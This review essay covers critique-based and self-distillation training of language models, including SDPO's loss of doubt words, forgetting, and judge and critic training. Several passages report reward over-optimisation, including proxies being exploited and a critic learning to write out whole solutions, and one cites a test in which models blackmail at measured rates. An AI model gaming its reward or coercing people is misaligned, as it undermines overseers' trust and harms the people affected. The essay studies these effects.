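*Thinking models*, which reason at length before they answer, often interrupt their reasoning with phrases such as "Wait, hold on. Is that correct?" Kim and colleagues counted uses of ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". They picked 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, and varied what the prompt contained besides the problem.

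| Added to the problem | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote while it had the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Doubt words fell from 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 5, so shorter answers alone don't explain why there were fewer of them.

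The team defines how much the added text reveals as a conditional mutual information:

information = H(correct response | problem) − H(correct response | problem, added text)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four responses are equally likely to be the correct one, H is 2 bits. Text that rules out two of them reduces H to 1 bit, so it carries 1 bit of information.

Kim and colleagues ranked the four prompts by reasoning about how much each reveals, not by calculating it. A prompt with nothing added reveals nothing about the solution, and neither part of the solution nor an answer derived from it can reveal more than the whole. These arguments don't determine the order of the two middle rows. The team assumed that the derived answer reveals more than the partial solution, which is consistent with the derived answer's higher accuracy.

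### What training passes on

The team then trained the same model to imitate 800 correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 54.79% to 51.04% when it had written the answers unaided, and to 20.21% when it had written them with access to the full solution. On the easier MATH500, accuracy fell from 92.19% to 90.93% with the unaided answers and to 65.52% with the answers written with the solution.

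Both sets contained only correct answers, so wrong answers can't explain the difference. But the unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, so the model may have lost useful intermediate steps as well as expressions of doubt.

On-policy self-distillation also reduced accuracy. SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut AIME24 accuracy by about 40% of its original value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The loss was smaller when the prompt gave the solution without its reasoning. The loss also varied by model. It was 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on.

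One AIME24 problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read the same way, add up to 99. After SDPO, the model correctly worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9 and those in the top row add up to 8, but it then left out the top-row condition and answered 1,000. After GRPO, the model rechecked its constraints several times and gave the correct answer, 45. This is a single hand-picked problem, but it shows the kind of error the model might have caught if it had written another "wait" and rechecked its work.

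To test whether the missing doubt causes the loss, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with one change:

advantage of a doubt word = min(GRPO's advantage, −0.5)

This made the ten words less likely even when they appeared in a correct attempt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. The team calls this causal evidence. It supports their explanation, but penalising any ten common words might disrupt a model's reasoning, whatever the words mean. Repeating the experiment with ten equally common neutral words would test that.

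*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in five thinking models. Putting worked solutions in the teacher's prompt lowered each model's average accuracy across three mathematics competitions, by up to 17% of its original value.

They also separated the effect of the solutions from that of distillation. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B, which was given only the problems, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher was also given worked solutions, accuracy fell to 35.0%. Both runs used distillation and short training attempts, so these probably don't explain the modest gap between the results.

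The losses are easy to miss in tests that limit answers to a short length. When Kaur and colleagues set the limit between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better. At limits of 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the originals or fell behind, because the originals made better use of the extra tokens.

### Why chemistry improved and mathematics didn't

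In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry experiment, SDPO produced fewer doubt words and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from the mathematics results to *task coverage*, the range of problems in training. The 2,400 chemistry questions fell into only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test used the same types. The mathematics data contained about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used unfamiliar ones.

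A model trained hundreds of times on one routine can usually follow it without expressing uncertainty. On an unfamiliar problem, it has to search for a method, and expressing uncertainty can lead it to abandon a bad one.

The team tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems.

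On AIME24 and MATH500, GRPO's results improved as the team added training problems. SDPO reduced accuracy the most when trained on the fewest problems, and even the full data set left the model below its starting accuracy. Narrow training therefore still does harm, but anyone who tests only on similar problems will miss it.

### Would a critique do the same?

The harmful text in these experiments was a solution, not a critique, and a solution leaves the teacher nothing to search for. After a comment such as "you added the denominators", the teacher still has to find the correct sum, so it makes sense to write "wait" straight after the mistake. But a critique that includes the entire corrected derivation, like Kara and Ersoy's, could suppress doubt as much as a solution does.

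Researchers could test this by training copies of one thinking model with different text in the teacher's prompt: a solution, a critique that doesn't reveal the answer, a critique of some other problem, or nothing. They would then need to test each copy on unfamiliar problems, with a generous limit on response length, and measure its accuracy and how often it uses words that express doubt.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) comes close to this design. It replaces the solution with a critique and uses a critique of another problem as a placebo. After a mistake, the critique made the teacher more likely to predict words of self-correction, while the solution did not. Training on critiques also beat GRPO, and critiques the model wrote itself produced most of the gain. This suggests critiques can encourage doubt where it is useful. But the teacher's predictions just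 after an error are only indirect evidence of how a trained model will behave on a long, unfamiliar problem.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, ranks types of help by how far they presuppose the solution, with the final answer at the risky end and feedback on errors at the safe end. Robert and Qader warn that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone did less harm than a full solution, which contradicts the ranking at its risky end.

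Zhao and colleagues obtained small gains in mathematics with worked solutions, which seems to conflict with all this. But Kim and colleagues point out that the teacher in that experiment had thinking switched on and the student had it off. The student could have been learning from the teacher's longer reasoning rather than from the solution.

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights improved even when its teacher saw only the problem. When teacher and student used the same mode, however, the model improved only if the teacher had a complete solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites an experiment in which an unrelated problem and its solution worked about as well as the solution to the actual problem. Some of the reported benefit of solutions may therefore have little to do with their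 content.

Trainees in Goodman and Wood's factory simulations also explored less when their feedback was more specific. In both cases, guidance reduces practice at recovering when something goes wrong. However, the trainees lost their lead but didn't fall behind, whereas the models ended up worse than before training. A trainee can presumably start exploring again once the guidance stops, but a model in training never has the solution in its own prompt, and the updates make its exploratory words less likely from then on.

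### Attempts to preserve doubt

The simplest remedy is to ask the teacher to sound less certain. Kim and colleagues told the teacher to solve each problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible. Words expressing doubt rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, and the trained model did slightly better but still lost much of its accuracy. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made the results worse, probably because a more confident student made the teacher more confident too.

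Kaur and colleagues avoided the harm by switching thinking off during training and back on for the test. Qwen3-4B then averaged 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% after training with thinking on. This prevented the drop but did not improve the model's average score.

Other methods limit what the teacher sees or how closely the student follows the teacher. *MASS* (2026) hides parts of the solution from the teacher. *DemoPSD* (2026) reduces the teacher's influence where teacher and student disagree strongly, on the theory that the solution is then driving the teacher's prediction. This kept the model's predictions more varied and gave better results when only the best of 16 attempts counted. Robert and Qader report that DemoPSD also beat both GRPO and SDPO. Another method they describe gives the teacher a list of criteria for a good answer. It preserved variety but improved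 accuracy only a little.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

No remedy has won general acceptance, and tests as small as AIME make them hard to compare.

### The dispute over forgetting

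Training on a new task can also damage skills a model already had. After training Qwen3-8B on programming, Hübotter and colleagues tested it on following precise instructions, on two sets of realistic user requests, and on broad knowledge. The average score was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. SDPO scored higher than GRPO on all four tests, but never by more than one point. The SDPO model had also learned more programming, so its smaller drop wasn't simply because it had changed less.

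Wang, Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), after training models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned mathematics and science faster than GRPO, but the gains didn't last. Its AIME score rose from 32.71% to 56.42% after the mathematics stage, then fell to 34.38% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 9.93%, below the untrained model's 48.90%. With a teacher whose weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each update, the model collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

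Robert and Qader consider the disagreement unresolved, and note that one team trained on a single task and the other on a sequence. Other results in *Denser ≠ Better* suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues also trained models on programming alone, as Hübotter and colleagues had. SDPO then beat GRPO on six of the eight tests outside programming with the fixed teacher, but on only three with the faster-moving teacher. The two papers may agree about a single programming task with a stable teacher, and differ only because Wang and colleagues went on to train on further tasks.

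Different training settings also weaken the comparison with GRPO. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO, and trained SDPO on 32 problems per update rather than 8. They found that SDPO changed the weights more and attribute this to its detailed feedback, but larger steps would also change the weights more. Kim and colleagues' result with a lower learning rate suggests that smaller steps might only delay the damage.

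The limit on answer length may also distort the scores. Wang and colleagues' main model appears to be Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scored 80.4% on AIME when Kaur and colleagues allowed it 38,912 tokens, but Wang and colleagues report a starting score of 32.71%. They capped answers at 14,336 tokens in training. If they used a similar cap in testing, SDPO may have raised the score largely by making answers short enough to finish. That would explain why training on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.63%.

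Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect more forgetting. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time and training raises this to 50%. The smallest such change in KL divergence doubles the probability of every correct answer and cuts the probability of every wrong answer by a third. A teacher given one particular solution also shifts probability among the correct answers, toward those that resemble that solution, which moves the model further than is needed to reach 50%.

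The proof is about SDPO's target, and GRPO doesn't necessarily make the smallest possible change either. The idea that larger changes lead to more forgetting is an assumption based on earlier experiments.

Two remedies helped when the model was trained on mathematics alone. Updating the teacher every ten steps, instead of a little at every step, raised the average on five tests from 65.34% to 71.84%. Combining the weights from before and after training raised the score on logic puzzles from 74.50% to 79.38% but lowered the AIME score from 56.42% to 50.21%. These results don't show whether either remedy would prevent a collapse over four tasks.

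### Comments applied too widely

A correct comment can also do harm if a model *over-generalises* it, for example, when one user's request to leave out n changes the answer for everyone.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured this with 100 comments, each meant for certain situations. One example was a request not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. They compared several ways of giving the comments to Mistral-7B. The scores below measure how much the model's answers changed in response to a comment. Change is desirable only where the comment applies.

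| Method | Change where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on ranked pairs (DPO) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Over-generalisation can also occur when the comment is given in the prompt rather than used for training. The model changed many answers it should have left alone, even though it was instructed to apply the comment only where relevant. Asking it to reason first reduced these unwanted changes, but also prevented many of the wanted ones.

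C3PO, the team's own method, trains the model to follow a comment only where it applies. GPT-4 writes some requests to which the comment applies and some similar requests to which it doesn't. The model learns to prefer its revised answers on the first kind, and to keep its original answers on the second kind and on unrelated requests. Of the methods tested, C3PO best balanced following the comment where it applied with leaving other answers unchanged. GPT-4 also judged most of the answers, so the scores partly depend on how GPT-4 interprets the scope of each comment.

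Wang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in SDPO training that used no comments. Scores mostly improved on tests very close to the training task or very far from it, and the largest losses were on tests in between. Accuracy on GPQA fell after SDPO training on any one of the four subjects. C3PO's near-miss requests guard against this kind of interference, but someone must know in advance where a comment stops applying.

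Tayal and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which models follow even incorrect critiques. If every critique in the training data is sound, a model trained to revise its answers in response to critiques gets little training in rejecting bad ones. By analogy with C3PO, developers could include some wrong critiques and train the model to keep its original answer when it receives them.

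## Critiques where no answer can be checked

Training a model to reject wrong critiques only works if someone knows which critiques are wrong. A developer can check a critique of code by running the revised program. A story, a piece of advice or a refusal has no such test, so the only evidence about a critique is someone else's judgement. Scalar rewards have the same weakness here, since a person or a model has to choose the number. The question is therefore whether a model learns more from a fallible judge's written critiques or from its scores.

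### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Anthropic was using model-written critiques in training by 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles about harm and had a model use them to criticise its own answers.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they prompted it to revise the answer, it advised the user against the idea. They collected four rounds of critique and revision for each of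 182,831 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle in each round. They then trained a model to give the revised answers without seeing the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful. Scheurer and colleagues also trained on revised outputs, in their case summaries, but here the model critiqued its own answers.

The team also checked whether the critiques were necessary by asking for revisions without them. A reward model trained on human judgements of harm scored both kinds of revision. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally better than its first answers. Perhaps a capable model needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. The team kept the critiques partly because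 they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The test compared only the revisions, so it doesn't show whether training on one kind would have produced a better-behaved model.

Much of the remaining improvement came from a scalar reward. The model trained on revisions wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot was less harmful than the model trained only to be helpful but more harmful than one trained on human labels. Afterwards, it was less harmful than both.

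With too much training in the reward stage, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. This is *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent.

### An expert who can judge only a few attempts

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks for which a good judge exists but doesn't have time to judge every attempt. A strong language model served as the expert in place of a human. For each attempt it received, the expert wrote a long critique and then gave a score out of 100. A weaker reward model, the *proxy*, learned from these critiques and scores, and scored the many attempts that were not sent to the expert. The policy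 learned only from the proxy's scores.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a research proposal in AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy started as a copy of the model in training. To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured the other methods against these gains:

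gap recovered = gain with the method / gain with direct expert scores

| How the proxy learned to score | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics based on critiques, placed in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
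| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

With more expert samples, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap for stories too, but it then needed only three times fewer samples than direct training. Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where Haiku judged at least as well without them. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from this kind of guidance.

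Over-optimisation limited every method. Training on an untrained proxy's scores improved the stories for at most a few hundred steps, after which the expert's opinion of them fell. The remedy was to collect new critiques of the policy's current stories and retrain the proxy. In one experiment, Ye and Benton restarted the policy from scratch with proxies from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from critiques of the original model's stories, did not.

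They also tested the expert's scores and written critiques separately. One proxy for stories was trained only to predict the expert's scores, using as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run. Each time they updated this proxy, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Another proxy was trained only on the critiques. Given the expert's critique, it wrote its own assessment and score, and was then trained to produce that assessment without the critique in its prompt. This is similar to the self-teacher, but applied to a judge. It recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a version trained on both critiques and scores.

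This is good evidence that the critiques contained what the proxy needed, but it doesn't prove that scores are a poor way to train a judge. The proxies trained on text wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the proxy trained on scores gave only a number. Reasoning alone might have made the score-trained proxy harder to exploit. A better comparison would have both kinds of proxy reason first, and reward one of them only for matching the expert's score. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

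More importantly for the comparison with scalar rewards, the expert's scores define 100% on the scale, so recovering the whole gap means doing as well as direct training on scores from the same expert. The text therefore reduced the data needed without raising the limit. Because the policy never read a critique, the experiment can't show whether critiques would have improved it further.

The savings may also be smaller with human experts. Ye and Benton measure savings in samples, and critiques add no work for their expert model because it writes one before every score anyway. A person can score a story much faster than she can explain the score in detail. If writing a critique triples her time per story, a threefold saving in samples saves her no time, and a twentyfold saving in samples becomes roughly a sevenfold saving in time. Claude Opus also both wrote the critiques and graded the final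 attempts, so the results show how well a policy can learn to write stories that Claude scores highly, and human readers may judge those stories differently.

### Right verdicts with bad critiques

A *generative reward model* is a judge that reasons in writing before it decides. Developers often train one by showing it two answers, having it critique both and pick one, and rewarding it if the choice matches a person's. But a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge writes a sound critique for 60% of pairs and always chooses correctly there, but guesses on the other 40%. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will come with a bad critique but earn the same reward as the rest.

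*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones and found that, when the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critic had objected to historical errors in the rejected answer. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom leads to the right number.

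A weakness of the measure is that a judge gets no credit for a good point the person left out, because a critique counts as flawed if its main points don't overlap enough with the person's.

The team's remedy uses the same overlap as part of the reward:

- wrong verdict: 0
- right verdict: 1
- right verdict, and a critique whose main points largely match the human critique: 1 + λ

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. Another language model decides whether the critiques match. Such a model is a poor judge of critiques when it has no human critique for comparison. On 49 examples that the team labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time without a human critique and 86% of the time with one. The exact figures are uncertain with so few examples, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

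Human critiques are expensive, and most collections of human preferences contain only the verdicts, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. They kept updating this model as the judge's writing changed. Across seven tests, they report an average accuracy of 64.8% for a judge with 7 billion weights, compared with 61.6% for the same judge without the bonus. But the seven scores they list average 63.4%, which makes the gain about two points instead of three. When they used each judge to train a chatbot, other models rated the chatbot trained with the bonus better 52% of the time and the one trained without it better 39% of the time. The rest were ties.

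Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, later tried to reproduce the benefit with judges trained on two other models, but the bonus hardly changed average accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 66.3% with the bonus and 65.9% without it. On Gemma 3 12B, it was 67.2% with the bonus and 67.4% without it.

They argue that a single bonus throws away most of what the human critic wrote, which is the same complaint that critics of scalar rewards make about training in general. Their own method turns critiques into checklists. From 12,000 human critiques, a model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and it then writes lists for 48,000 more pairs that have only a verdict. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. The critique's score is

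2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points, misses two and gets one wrong scores 6/10. The formula penalises a false statement more than an omission. If the judge gets the verdict on a pair wrong in every attempt, it revises one attempt with the marked checklist in its prompt. A successful revision is then used to train the judge to assess the pair without the checklist.

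These judges averaged 69.2% and 70.3%, about three points above judges trained on verdicts alone. On Gemma, removing the checklist score from the reward raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had converted the human critiques into checklists and supplied the training examples for marking them, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. Accuracy rose with the number of human critiques, but each additional critique also brought more annotations from Qwen.

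### Critics that miss the main problem

An accurate critique can still be of little use if it concerns something trivial. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested this by damaging 326 short stories in known ways. They translated some copies back and forth between English and German until the wording got worse, swapped two neighbouring sentences in others and deleted a sentence from the rest. Eight models gave feedback on the damaged and original stories, and people rated 1,920 of the responses. Most of the feedback was specific, and the suggestions were mostly correct, but the models often commented on small issues and missed the biggest one.

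Praise was unreliable too. The prompts told the models to call a story perfect if they found no problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the eight, but only 52% of the stories it called perfect were undamaged originals. That is better than chance, since originals made up a quarter of the stories, but a policy rewarded whenever a model called its story perfect would often be rewarded for damaged ones. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better.

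Models also comment on different points than teachers do. For *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) collected 564 drafts by university students with their instructors' comments. They split human and model feedback into single points and matched each instructor's points with the most similar model points. They then scored the model's feedback from 0 to 1, combining the share of the model's points that matched with the share of the instructor's points that the model found. None of the 74 combinations of model and settings scored above 0.4, and scores fell as models made more comments.

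Accurate comments can still get a low score. If an instructor makes two points and a model makes eight, including both of the instructor's, a quarter of the model's points match and the combined score is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.4. Another instructor might also have chosen different points. The instructors mostly asked questions and invited students to reflect, which differs from listing corrections. The low score still matters for training because a student can skip the six minor comments, but a model trained on revisions that follow all eight learns the minor preferences along with the important ones.

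Bad critiques are easier to remove when the answer can be checked. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model criticise a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. It keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The relevance check would work for stories, but the correctness check would not. If a revised story faithfully follows bad advice, only a judge who recognises that the advice was bad can exclude it, and that judge may share the critic's blind spots.

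### Training better critics

Critics that choose trivial points or give vague advice can be trained with rewards for better feedback. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used the human ratings from Rashkin and colleagues' study to build three small reward models. These models score whether feedback addresses the story's biggest problem (priority), applies only to this story (specificity), and would improve the story if followed (actionability). The researchers then used GRPO to train a critic on the average of the three scores. Five people with writing or editing experience rated the resulting feedback from 1 to 5.

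| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on all three | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Surprisingly, training on actionability alone also produced the best ratings for priority. One reason might be that following advice improves a story more when the problem is serious. The priority reward may also be too crude, since it agreed with human ratings less closely than the other two rewards. Actionability was most strongly linked to the overall rating and specificity least, although specificity was so high throughout that it could make little difference.

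None of the three rewards measures whether the criticism is true. A critic could invent a plot hole and explain clearly how to fix it. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but note that only 2.8% of their critic's feedback got the lowest overall rating. The raters also judged whether the advice would help without seeing a writer use it.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, did look at the revisions. They first compared smaller and larger critics. A judge rated the larger critics' comments as better, but on average a given model's revisions improved hardly any more with those comments than with the smaller critics'. So the team trained a critic for one particular learner. After each revision, a judge scored the critique on whether it named a real weakness, whether the learner followed it, and whether that aspect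 of the text improved. The critic received this score as its reward.

Qwen3-8B then revised its answers on WritingBench, where its first attempts averaged 72.3, with different feedback in its prompt.

| Feedback before the revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different answer | 0.55 |
| Comments from an untrained critic with 120 billion weights | 1.49 |
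| The trained critic's comments on this answer | 2.78 |

This is a rare experiment on open-ended writing that controls for the benefit of a second try. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would have come without any feedback. The rest depended on the comments being about the answer under revision, because comments on a different answer did slightly worse than none. The trained critic had only 8 billion weights, so greater knowledge of writing can't explain its advantage over the larger critic, though a 120-billion-weight judge supplied the rewards used to train it.

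The team then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the better revisions to its first attempts. Its unaided score rose to 76.0, or to 76.7 when the critic and learner took turns improving. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the answers of the model that scored 76.0 in 42 cases and the original model's in 3. But training on revisions prompted by the untrained large critic gave 75.4, so most of the lasting gain didn't require a specially trained critic. Critiques may not have been necessary either, because a judge selected the revisions that improved on the first attempt, and the team didn't try training on revisions selected the same way but written without critiques. They also didn't train the model directly on the judge's scores, so the results don't show how critiques compare with scalar rewards.

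Rewarding a critic for results can backfire. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards a critic when another model, whose weights stay fixed, then completes its task. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 25 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On tasks that a model can solve in one pass, however, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. A story critic could do the same, producing good revisions by rewriting the story itself instead of critiquing it.

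### Explaining good conduct

Anthropic's more recent reports on training Claude's conduct are more about explanations than critiques. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others could work better, and that combining the two seemed to work best. Clauday's news post about the report, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, gives figures for a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3%.

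In a related method, model spec midtraining, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme first train a model on documents that discuss its intended values and the reasons for them, then on demonstrations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that this improved behaviour even in situations that never came up in training. According to Anthropic's account of the method, the problem with demonstrations alone is that they can fit more than one rule. A model shown an assistant refusing to blackmail an executive might learn never to mention anyone's secrets, or it might learn not to coerce people, and training it on the reason for the refusal can determine which rule it learns.

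These texts are instruction, though, and not feedback as defined here, because they don't respond to anything the model has attempted. The comparisons are also with demonstrations, so they aren't direct evidence about scalar rewards. They do suggest a more direct experiment, which would train one copy of a model on critiques that only correct its conduct, a second on critiques that also give the reason, and a third on scores from the same judge, then test all three in situations unlike those in training.

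## Where human learners and models differ

The case for training on critiques rests partly on experiments with pupils, but even when the results look similar, a finding about pupils is evidence about models only if the same cause is at work in both. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helps people less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need it probably gain the least. Small models likewise gained less from SDPO than larger ones did. But Kluger and DeNisi think feedback can take up mental resources that a hard task requires, whereas the small models apparently couldn't use the feedback in their prompts. There is therefore no reason to expect that a gentler comment, which might help a novice, would help a small model.

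To apply this test, researchers have to identify what caused an effect in people, then look for a step in training where the same cause could operate. Some causes are informational. A comment can locate an error or suggest something the learner hasn't tried, and either could help a model too. Others are motivational, such as interest, confidence and the wish to look clever, and these are much harder to find in a weight update.

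### Attention to the task and to the self

Kluger and DeNisi explain their mixed results with *feedback intervention theory*, which makes three claims. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap. Their attention is limited, and they act only on the gaps they attend to. Feedback shifts their attention, so it changes which gaps they act on.

A learner's attention can be on the details of a task, the task as a whole or the self. Reading "you added the denominators" will probably make a pupil think about one step of her calculation, while "you came bottom of the class" will probably make her think about herself. The theory predicts that feedback works less well as attention moves toward the self, because thoughts about the self compete with the task and stir up emotions that interfere with it. In Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, feedback had weaker effects when it contained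 either praise or destructive criticism, both of which are about the person.

Kluger and DeNisi write that their theory mostly concerns motivation and leaves learning processes aside. It therefore covers the part of feedback least likely to apply to models. Language models have a component called attention, but it calculates how much each token draws on earlier ones. Irrelevant text in a prompt can interfere with that calculation, but there is no obvious reason why text about the model should interfere more than other irrelevant text.

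Feedback made people do worse in more than a third of comparisons. If attention to the self caused much of that harm, we can't use that figure to predict how often critiques will harm models. Models can get worse for other reasons, such as learning to stop expressing doubt.

### Harsh criticism and praise

*Negative effects of destructive criticism* (Baron, 1988) reports an experiment in which 83 undergraduates received constructive or destructive criticism of their work. Those who received destructive criticism felt angrier and more tense, and were more inclined to resist the critic in future disagreements. In another experiment, with 106 undergraduates, those who received destructive criticism set lower goals and felt less capable on two further tasks than those who received constructive criticism or no feedback. A model in training can't lower its goal in response to criticism, because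 the developer sets the objective.

Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues (2015), in *Subtly offending feedback*, quote some of Baron's destructive wording: "I wasn't impressed at all. The whole thing needs to be fixed." The critic then suggested a lack of effort or talent. The constructive version was considerate, didn't blame the student, and was also more specific. Students in the destructive condition therefore received less information as well as an insult, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

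Later studies separated the effects of harsh language from those of blaming a person's traits. According to Krings and colleagues, Hareli and Hess (2008) found that blaming a failure on someone's lasting traits hurt feelings even without harsh language, and Raver and colleagues (2012) found that harsh language made people angry even when the critic didn't blame a particular trait. Krings and colleagues then showed 132 students films of a professor giving friendly feedback that made small mistakes seem serious, for example by explaining them at excessive length. The students judged this less fair than constructive feedback but fairer than openly destructive feedback. Because people can take offence at a long explanation, critics have a reason to be brief with them that doesn't apply when the learner is a model.

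Workplace research on criticism also mixes the effects of information and insult. In *When Feedback Crosses the Line*, Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues (2026) studied 402 American employees and linked destructive criticism to lasting emotional damage, worse performance and higher turnover. They include public shaming and attacks on character in such criticism, but also judgement without guidance, which would be a poor critique for any learner.

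Praise can make feedback less effective by taking the place of information. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) tested six kinds of feedback, written by GPT-5 for multiple-choice biology questions, on 321 high-school students. After a plain explanation, 64.2% of students who had answered wrongly got the question right on their next try, the highest rate of the six. The rate was significantly lower for feedback with added praise, and more than half of those messages gave no concrete guidance on what to revise. If the missing guidance was the cause, such feedback would also be less useful for training a model.

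It probably wasn't the whole cause. A version with concrete revision steps and checklists also did significantly worse than the plain explanation, so additions can make an explanation less effective even when they are informative. Furuhashi and colleagues measured only immediate revision and excluded messages that indirectly gave away the answer.

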